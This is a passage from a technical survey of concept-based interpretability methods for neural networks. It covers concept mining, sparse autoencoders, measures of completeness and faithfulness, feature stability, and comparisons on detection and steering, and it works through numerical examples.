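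Enlarging a segment changes its scale and proportions, and the grey filling may itself affect the network. In 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues proposed HU-MCD, which avoids both steps, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. HU-MCD takes segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, and keeps each one in place at its original size. The image passes through the network being explained with a mask, and from the second layer onwards the method discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. HU-MCD then groups the segments so that each group lies close to a low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane through the latent space. The concept is represented by this subspace instead of a single vector.

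Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends. MCD also uses subspaces but works on cells of the activation map, so the segments probably account for much of the improvement. The Segment Anything Model learned from outlines annotated by people, so it cuts images along boundaries that people find natural, but the network under study may divide them differently.

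### Factorising the activations

Clustering puts each segment into exactly one group, even if it shows both fur and grass. Matrix factorisation allows several concepts to contribute to the same activations. Take 100 images and a layer with 7 by 7 cells and 512 channels. Each cell supplies one row of a matrix A, which therefore has 100 × 49 = 4,900 rows and 512 columns. The method looks for two smaller matrices such that

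A ≈ S·P.

With ten concepts, S has 4,900 rows and 10 columns, and P has 10 rows and 512 columns. Each row of P is a concept vector, and each row of S holds one cell's ten scores. A cell's activations are approximately s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s₁₀p₁₀. For a single image, A and S have 49 rows each and P stays the same, so each concept's 49 scores form a 7 by 7 map of where it occurs.

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that the main mining methods all minimise ‖A − S·P‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of S·P, each under its own constraint.

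| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, as in ACE | each row of S has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | one concept per activation vector |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the rows of P have length 1 and stand at right angles | smallest error, but scores may be negative |
| Non-negative factorisation, as in ICE | S and P contain no negative numbers | concepts add up and never cancel |
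| Sparse autoencoder | a neural network computes S from A, with at most K non-zero scores per row | few active concepts out of many |

A toy layer with two channels shows the difference. Suppose one cell shows only stripes, with activations (4, 0), another shows only an eye, with (0, 2), and a third shows both, with (4, 2). Non-negative factorisation with two concepts finds p₁ = (4, 0) and p₂ = (0, 2), and the third cell scores 1 on each. K-means has to put the third cell in a single group, and its best solution joins it with the first cell. Their centre is (4, 1), which represents stripes with half an eye, and the squared error is 2. PCA without centring reproduces all three cells exactly, but its vectors are about (0.96, 0.29) and (−0.29, 0.96). The cell with only stripes therefore scores −1.16 on the second vector, and a negative amount of a concept is hard to interpret.

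*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the comparison to concept bottleneck models, whose concept values are also non-negative. In both cases, the possible combinations of concept vectors form a cone in latent space.

Results from real networks match the toy case. Fel and colleagues applied three of the methods to ten ImageNet classes and measured the reconstruction error. They also repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images and compared the resulting concept vectors. Zhang and colleagues had already tested the same three methods with 157 people, who matched a highlighted image region to one of five concepts. The table gives the results for ResNet50, a common image classifier. Lower numbers are better in the first two columns, and guessing would give 20% in the last.

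| Method | Reconstruction error | Change between subsets | Correct matches by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 38% |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.14 | 74% |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 66% |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, but its concepts are the hardest for people to understand. It may also miss a dog's head if every picture of the class contains one, because it finds directions in which the pictures differ. Non-negative factorisation is a reasonable compromise, though its advantage over clustering in tests with human subjects is less certain than it looks in the table. Zhang and colleagues tested three combinations of network and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in only one, which is not the one in the table.

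### CRAFT

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) combine ideas from ACE and ICE. They cut rectangular crops from the images, which need no grey filling, average each channel over all positions, and factorise the resulting vectors. For a given class, they use the images that the network assigns to it, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. In one example, a network classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in pictures of people shovelling.

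If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. The idea is that late layers merge different patterns of the same class that an earlier layer still keeps separate. In an odd-one-out test, this raised the accuracy of 37 laypeople from 61% to 67%. The improvement for 36 machine-learning experts, from 70% to 75%, was not statistically significant.

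CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score, because the derivatives behind it are noisy in layers far from the output. It multiplies each concept's scores by a random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how much the network's output Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y),

which is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed. Suppose Y = 3M₁ + M₂. Each multiplier has a variance of 1/12, so the output's variance is 9/12 + 1/12, and the two indices are 0.9 and 0.1. A count of positive derivatives would give both concepts a perfect score.

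In CRAFT's test of whether explanations help, people studied a network's answers together with explanations and then predicted its answers on new images. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations. For a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, ACE 1.15 and the best heatmap method 1.34. CRAFT's lead over heatmaps was much smaller for fossil leaves, at 1.15 to 1.13. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than without them, and no other method clearly helped.

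### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT and ICE compress a layer with hundreds of channels into 10 or 25 concepts. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, usually learns more concept vectors than the layer has activations. This approach is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, as long as only a few concepts occur at once. Thousands of directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in a 512-dimensional space, but they interfere little if most are inactive.

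The autoencoder is a small network with two parts. For an activation vector a, the encoder computes a list z of m scores, one per concept, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d are the concept vectors, usually called features, and together they form the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

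‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

over a large number of inputs. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, pushes scores towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. The columns of W_d normally have a fixed length of 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink all the scores, lengthen the columns to compensate, and avoid the penalty without activating fewer features. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest scores for each input.

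The penalty matters because a large dictionary can describe the same activations in many ways. Let a = (1, 1), and let the dictionary contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two features together reconstruct a with scores of 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. The third reconstructs it alone with a score of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a single feature for a combination that occurs often. This may be what an analyst wants if the combination is a concept in its own right, such as "zebra", but if it is two separate concepts that happen to occur together, the autoencoder has merged them.

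Sparse autoencoders became popular with language models, where each token (a word or part of one) has its own activation vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used dictionaries of up to about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, whose token vectors have 4,096 entries. Researchers have since applied the technique to image networks, as in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). It is useful for vision transformers because they produce negative activations, which non-negative factorisation cannot handle, as Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. One sparse autoencoder can also serve every class, whereas ACE, ICE and CRAFT normally start again for each.

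### Naming the results

To name a mined concept, an analyst looks at the inputs that score highest on it and writes a description that fits them. A dictionary of 131,000 features is too large to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. Both procedures work only if the highest-scoring inputs share something that a short phrase can express.

People often disagree about how to name a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of word matters because a network that detects people should respond to a picture of somebody's back, while a network that detects faces should not.

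Some concepts get no name. In the HU-MCD study, people found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts and 46% of ACE's recognisable. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts described differently from the other candidates, the figures fell to 61% and 38%. Duplicates are a known weakness of ACE, which once returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts with similarly high importance. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network distinguishes the three surfaces or whether the method should have merged them.

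An analyst's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have named a concept correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with ResNet50, people's average confidence was about 78% with both PCA and non-negative factorisation, but they were right only about half as often with PCA as with non-negative factorisation. The top examples can also mislead, because a description that fits the ten images that activate a concept most strongly may not fit the hundreds that activate it more weakly.

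A name can describe the pattern correctly and still give the wrong impression of the network. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, compared three methods on a network that recognises grey hair in portraits. The top concept was hair according to CRAFT, the forehead according to ICE, and facial features according to their own method. The network may not rely on hair, even though hair is the most natural answer. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) treats readability, or how well people can understand a concept, as separate from faithfulness.

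### Completeness

Even a set of well-named, important concepts may leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how well the network can do its job if it receives only the concept scores. A small additional network, g, turns the scores back into activations for the layer, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from these. The completeness score is

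η = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

Suppose the network is right 90% of the time, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 74% of the time. Completeness is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. A low score is a reason to look for more concepts. A high score with concepts nobody understands suggests that the network relies on something people have no words for.

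Completeness is a score for a set of concepts as a whole. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs yes if an odd number of features is present, where each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all the features but one can still only guess the output, so leaving out a single concept reduces completeness from 1 to 0. Their method, ConceptSHAP, divides this score among the concepts using Shapley values from game theory, which average what a concept adds over all the orders in which one could add the concepts. With two features in this example, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets 0.5.

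They also use completeness to mine concepts, learning the concept vectors and g together so that the network's predictions from the scores are as accurate as possible. Two further terms in the objective pull each vector towards the image patches most similar to it and push different vectors apart.

The completeness score has two weaknesses. First, it compares only accuracies, and two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If the network and its concept-based version are each right on 90% of the images, completeness is 1, although they may disagree on as many as 20% of them. Second, g can do a good deal of computation that the explanation doesn't show, because Yeh and colleagues use a network with 500 hidden units for it.

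### Faithfulness

Non-negative factorisation reconstructs activations without accounting for how the rest of the network uses them. A small reconstruction error can therefore change the prediction if the classifier is sensitive to its direction, while a large error in another direction may have no effect on it. Bhusal and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the activations of correctly classified images with CRAFT's reconstructions, which reduced accuracy on the class "train" from 100% to 40%.

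Their method, FACE, adds a second term to the objective:

½‖A − S·P‖² + λ·KL(h(A) ‖ h(S·P)).

Here h is the rest of the network, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The experiments compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on two networks and three datasets, with 25 concepts per class. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.22 for FACE, 0.24 for CRAFT and 0.36 for ICE. The gap was much wider for the smaller network MobileNetV2, where the divergences were 0.22, 0.40 and 0.47, respectively. However, FACE reconstructed the activations less accurately than ICE.

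This comparison favors FACE, because its objective includes the quantity being measured. Its guarantee is also fairly loose. Bhusal and colleagues cite Pinsker's inequality, which limits the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities to at most √(2·KL). For a divergence of 0.22, the limit is 0.66, which allows up to a third of the probability to move to other classes. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand the new concepts.

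Their other evidence comes from deletion and insertion tests. If the explanation is faithful, deleting the concepts in order of importance should make the network's accuracy fall quickly, and FACE did best on this measure too. The CRAFT and HU-MCD teams used similar tests. Kumar and Ahuja argue that such tests are unreliable because setting a concept's score to zero may not remove the concept, or may also disturb others. They add that the altered activations may be unlike any the network has received, in which case its response to them is weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

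Their alternative, SURF, tests what a reader could work out from the explanation. An explanation consists of concept scores for an image and an importance for each concept, so SURF multiplies each score by its importance, adds the products for each class, and compares the totals with the network's own. It uses no reconstruction or trained helper network. One of its error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, which equals the share of probability assigned to the wrong classes.

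Because nobody knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measures. They built a perfect explanation from the weights of the network's final layer, then randomized the importances, and finally randomized the concept vectors as well. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.86 and then to 0.88. The measure that Zhang and colleagues had used for ICE didn't change when the importances were randomized, because it ignores them. The completeness measure in its original form did worse, reproducing the network's top class for 9% of images with the perfect concepts and for 98% with the random ones.

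They then applied SURF to seven mining methods with five concepts per class. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 that classifies objects. CDISCO, the one method not yet mentioned, finds concepts with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.

| Method | Same top class as the network | Share of probability on wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
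| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.93 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. ICE almost always picks the right class but misplaces most of the probability, so agreement on the top class is not enough to establish faithfulness. The sparse autoencoder did best on this task, but MCD beat it on a task with facial attributes. On a third task, estimating people's ages, the autoencoder's explanations were off by 3.7 years on average.

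Methods that find concepts separately for each class score poorly on SURF. ICE fits a class's concepts only to images of that class, and SURF then uses them to predict the class's score on images of other classes. A user who only wants to know which parts of an image led the network to predict "rabbit" may not need concepts that can do this. Using more concepts would not necessarily help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, whereas the deletion tests had favoured HU-MCD. SURF currently applies only to a network's final layer, so the faithfulness of concepts from earlier layers remains largely unmeasured.

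### Whether retraining finds the same features

A sparse autoencoder may learn different features when trained with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the seed. With 131,000 features, only 30% of them appeared in both runs. They found this dependence on the seed across three language models, two datasets and several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose advise treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations, not as a list of the concepts the model uses.

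The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, pairs up the features of two runs to maximize their total similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. It counts a feature as shared only if both pairings agree and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

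Several groups have tried to make the features more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the independence of the encoder and decoder, and reports that aligning them makes separate runs considerably more similar for both L1 and TopK autoencoders. It also disputes the stability gains of *Archetypal SAE*, attributing them to shared initialisation. Runs that start from the same initial values can be expected to learn similar features.

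*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the low overlap between runs is less damaging than it looks. The researchers estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one would reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. An analyst could therefore train several autoencoders and use only the features that recur.

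The unstable features are not just noise, because different runs can recover the same subspace and divide it up differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional subspace with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Yet no vector in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would count no shared features. In such a case it makes more sense to treat the whole subspace as the concept, as HU-MCD does, than to try to name each vector.

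## Methods between the two, and experiments that compare them

The division into predefined and mined concepts assumes that whoever chooses the concepts also supplies the examples, so it does not fit some methods well. For instance, the engineer with the pedestrian detector might write down a list of body parts and let a pretrained model find them in the images. These concepts are predefined, but nobody has labelled an example. The engineer might instead train a sparse autoencoder and have a language model describe its features, in which case the concepts are mined without any person deciding what they mean.

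### Semantics and grounding

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still sorts methods by whether human annotations of the concepts are available. Knab and colleagues split that question into two. Concept semantics determines which concepts a model uses and what they mean, which produces a vocabulary. Concept grounding then connects each entry in the vocabulary to a pattern in the data, which produces a function that turns activations into concept values. For the pedestrian detector, semantics means deciding that "head" belongs in the vocabulary and that a helmet counts as a head, while grounding means fitting weights that respond to heads.

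In TCAV, a top-down method, somebody first chooses a concept such as "striped", and a classifier then learns to detect it. In ACE, a bottom-up method, clustering first finds a pattern, and somebody then names it, for example "jersey". A top-down method may start from a clear concept that the network does not encode, while a bottom-up method may find a pattern that the network encodes but no word describes.

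Of the 108 papers in the survey's table, 31 get both the semantics and the grounding from human labels, 37 get both from language models or vision-language models (which process images and text together), and only two get both from unsupervised methods alone.

### What people still have to supply

Some methods combine a few human labels with mining. A semi-supervised method such as CME learns from a small labelled set and many unlabelled images. Knab and colleagues describe a hybrid by Liu and colleagues that adds a bank of mined concepts to a fixed set of human-defined ones. The mined concepts recover information that the fixed set misses. Such a bank might have picked up the background in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment with swapped backgrounds. People still have to choose and label the fixed concepts, and inspect the mined ones to learn what they are. Labels can also be used to train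 the autoencoder itself, as in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026).

Rules can replace some concept labels. Suppose a driving network has units for "pedestrian" and "red light", and its training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". The engineer adds the rule that the car stops if either concept is present. This excludes many wrong concept values, since an image labelled "go" can contain neither. But if the "pedestrian" unit responds to red lights and the "red light" unit responds to pedestrians, the network still satisfies the rule on every image. Knab and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. People supply the rule and the task labels, and they would need at least a few concept labels to notice the swap.

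Label-free bottleneck models need no concept labels. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), a language model writes phrases that describe each class, and CLIP detects them in images. CLIP, a vision-language model, learned from images and their captions to place both in one vector space, so the similarity between an image and a phrase can serve as the concept's value. A linear function then predicts the class from these values. People supply the class names and the class labels of the training images.

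Some of the phrases describe things that a photograph can't show. For the arctic tern, the phrase with the largest weight describes where the bird breeds, which is Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. CLIP presumably connects this phrase with pictures of terns because it has learned facts about the species from captions. If so, the concept is little more than another name for the class, and an explanation that uses it is nearly circular.

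High accuracy does not show that the phrases are relevant, either. Let a be CLIP's vector for the image and each row of a matrix T be the vector of one phrase. The concept values are Ta, and a linear classifier W applied to them computes W(Ta) = (WT)a. If a has 512 entries and T has 512 linearly independent rows, a suitable W can reproduce any linear classifier on a, so 512 random phrases would do as well as relevant ones. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses a linearity problem of this kind by adding a non-linear layer between the concept values and the classifier, so that accuracy depends on how relevant the concepts are.

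A model can also name concepts after they are mined. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors without labels, uses CLIP's text vectors to name each feature with a word from a large vocabulary, and builds a bottleneck model from the result. People supply the vocabulary and the labels for the final task. One risk is that a feature gets the nearest word as its name even when no word in the vocabulary describes it. *AnyBottle* (2026) also starts from a pool of mined concepts, but keeps only those selected with guidance from a teacher model. It matches or exceeds the teacher's accuracy with roughly a tenth as many concepts as other annotation-free methods. It leaves to future work the question of whether the evidence for a concept is correct or merely reduces the error.

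Finally, a language model can write the labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare methods on 500 concepts. One language model had already written descriptions of the concepts, and another wrote texts containing each concept. The methods that learn from these texts are supervised, although no person provided the labels.

| | Grounding uses concept labels | Grounding uses no concept labels |
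|---|---|---|
| People decide what the concepts mean | TCAV and Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models (top-down) | ACE and CRAFT (bottom-up); human-written lists detected by CLIP (top-down) |
| A model decides what they mean | supervised methods of Wu and colleagues (top-down) | *Language in a Bottle* (top-down); *Discover-then-Name* (bottom-up) |

Schwalbe's question about supervision separates only the columns. Each cell on the right contains both methods whose concepts were chosen in advance and methods whose concepts were not, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the absence of labels. The difference matters because a top-down method can miss the background of the bird photographs, whether a person or a model writes the list of concepts.

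### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They fitted classifiers to the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods. They compared these with logistic regression on a small number of sparse autoencoder features, usually 16 or 128, selecting those whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

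Both methods used the labels, so the experiment compares labels applied to raw activations with labels applied to mined concepts. The encoder computes the features from the activations, so the features cannot contain more information. They may still help when examples are scarce or unreliable, because a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with the autoencoder as a candidate and once without it, and compared the scores on new texts. Adding the autoencoder did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, it also showed no advantage when up to half of the training labels were wrong or when the test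 texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder features, using classifiers that took each feature's maximum over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which the autoencoder outperformed the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they also gave the baselines a good way to use all the tokens, so a weak baseline accounted for much of the advantage.

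Results from physics support the same conclusion. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.925 for a linear classifier trained on labels to predict the error in a particle's estimated direction. No single autoencoder feature passed the validation criteria for that task. The comparison is uneven, however, because the classifier could combine all 256 activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reuses the 113 text tasks to compare mined dictionaries with one another.

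The experiment by Wu and colleagues helps explain why mined features do badly. They took their 500 concepts from existing descriptions of autoencoder features, which might seem to favour the autoencoder. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts containing it. The negative examples were ordinary responses to other instructions, and the test set also included harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense. Detection scores in the table are AUCs, averaged over two layers each of two Gemma-2 models. The steering scores, explained below, run from 0 to 2.

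| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

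The two autoencoder rows use the same dictionary. In the first, Wu and colleagues took the feature whose description defines the concept. In the second, they used the labelled texts to find the feature that best detects the concept. This raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the linear classifier. For most of these concepts, the dictionary seems to have contained a feature that detected the concept well but had the wrong description. In Knab and colleagues' terms, the semantics failed although the grounding was adequate. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic descriptions, which tend to name single words and miss more abstract ideas.

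The scores near the top should be interpreted with some caution. Counting words reaches 0.914 without using the network, so a detector could do well on these texts by responding to vocabulary alone.

### Steering with a known concept

Steering changes a language model's activations as it generates text, to make the text include a given concept. A second model rates each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on how well the text follows the user's instruction, and on fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score 0.

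Wu and colleagues found that plain prompting steered best and that most methods that change activations steered poorly. Whether a method uses labels does not fully explain the ranking. The linear classifier and the difference in means use the same labels, but the classifier steers worse than an unsupervised autoencoder feature, despite detecting concepts very well, and the difference in means steers better than both.

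One possible reason is that the best vector for detecting a concept may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite work by Haufe and colleagues on this and therefore steer with the decoder's vectors rather than the encoder's. Take a layer with activations (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is an unrelated disturbance that affects both channels. The weights (1, −1) detect the concept perfectly because n cancels out, but a stronger concept moves the activations along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activations is equivalent to raising s by 2 and lowering n by 1, so it also changes the unrelated disturbance. The difference in means avoids this if n has the same average in both groups, because the difference then lies along (1, 0). The same problem could affect TCAV, which takes derivatives along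 the weights of a linear classifier.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly reversed the earlier conclusion about autoencoders by using labelled data to name the features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold. Users often leave out secondary topics, so a high threshold, which excludes passing mentions, tends to score better. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag. To steer the model, they held the feature at a fixed value on every token.

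On several forums, these features scored about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA fine-tuning but below prompting. Filtering features for their effects on the output made only a modest difference, so features that matched a tag well usually also influenced the text as expected. These results support the view that wrong descriptions caused much of the earlier failure.

This result is weaker evidence that mined concepts can compete with labelled ones on a task set in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the dictionary matched best, while somebody who wants to steer towards a particular concept has to use whatever feature exists for it. The LoRA score also comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, and Stack Exchange tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. However, the gap between features and prompting almost closed when only the presence of the concept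 counted, and easier concepts alone would not explain that.

### Looking for labelled concepts among mined ones

Another way to compare the two kinds is to check whether a mined dictionary contains the concepts that people have labelled. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* does this by describing each method's concept vectors as forming a cone, the set of all vectors they can produce when added together with weights of zero or more. On this account, bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders differ only in how they select the cone. A labelled concept can be recovered from a mined dictionary if its vector lies inside the dictionary's cone.

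With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The labelled concept (3, 1) lies inside it, with weights 3 and 1. The labelled concept (1, −1) lies outside, and the nearest point of the cone is (1, 0). The coverage score is the squared length of the nearest point divided by the squared length of the concept, which gives 1/2 for (1, −1). In practice, the calculation also penalises large weights so that it uses only a few mined concepts.

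The paper compares autoencoders with bottleneck models on three image networks. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.17, while an untrained control with random weights had 0.87. Random vectors point in all directions, so their cone, the set of all their combinations with non-negative weights, can contain almost any vector. In the plane, the cone of just three vectors, (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), contains every vector, so every concept has a coverage of 1.

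The paper therefore adds other measures, including R², the share of variation in the bottleneck's concept values that a linear function of the autoencoder's features predicts. On ImageNet, R² was between 0.71 and 0.77 for trained autoencoders and between 0.20 and 0.32 for untrained ones. On bird photographs, it was between 0.81 and 0.96 for trained autoencoders and between 0.71 and 0.85 for untrained ones, so most of the apparent agreement there was present without training.

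Low coverage is also hard to interpret, because the test compares two kinds of vector. A bottleneck model's vectors are weights for detecting concepts, while an autoencoder's dictionary vectors are used to rebuild activations. In the example with the disturbance, the ideal dictionary contains (1, 0) for the concept and (1, 1) for the disturbance. The ideal detector (1, −1) lies outside their cone and has a coverage of 1/2, even though the dictionary is correct. The shared geometry is useful for describing both kinds of method, but their vectors are not interchangeable.

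Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid this problem by comparing when the concepts are active. They treat each feature as on or off and look for a small group of features that together match a human label. This allows for autoencoders that split "striped belly", for example into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, or into separate features for different kinds of bird.

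Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly. One feature is active on images 1 and 2, and another on images 3, 4 and 5. The procedure first selects the feature that fits best. Here that is the first one, which has perfect precision but covers only half of the striped-belly images, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. The procedure then adds the feature that best fits the images still missing. With the second feature, all four images are covered and image 5 is a false positive, which raises the F1 score to 0.89. The search stops when adding another feature no longer improves the score.

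A match might still result from a correlation, so Klotz and colleagues built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether the belly is solid or striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so moderate sizes gave the best compromise. The paper on concept cones also recommends a fairly small dictionary, with about twice as many features as the layer has activations.

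### Concepts that nobody specified

The tasks set by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues all start with a given concept. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains the negative results. In their view, autoencoders may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the analyst could not have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, an analyst may be familiar with "surprise" but not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

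Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding what makes headlines popular. It trains a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent the texts, selects the features that predict the number of clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The comparison with prompting is the most informative because prompting is a top-down method without human labels, in which the language model writes the list. Mining therefore has some advantage even over a list that takes little work to produce.

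A feature can also be useful for discovery even if it is too inaccurate for detection. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector of protests. But it can still lead an analyst to hypothesize that protests attract readers, and the analyst can then test this by labelling the headlines directly.

The division between known and unknown concepts is not strict. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's and found that an autoencoder feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, a flaw in the dataset that nobody had been looking for. An ordinary labelled classifier led to the same discovery, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. A labelled classifier can therefore reveal an unlisted concept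 if somebody examines what it responds to. However, it combines everything it relies on into one score, while an autoencoder can show several separate features.

Methods trained on labels can also do worse on a known concept than methods that don't use labels, if the labels are wrong. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single autoencoder feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than did logistic regression trained on the original labels. Across all test sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

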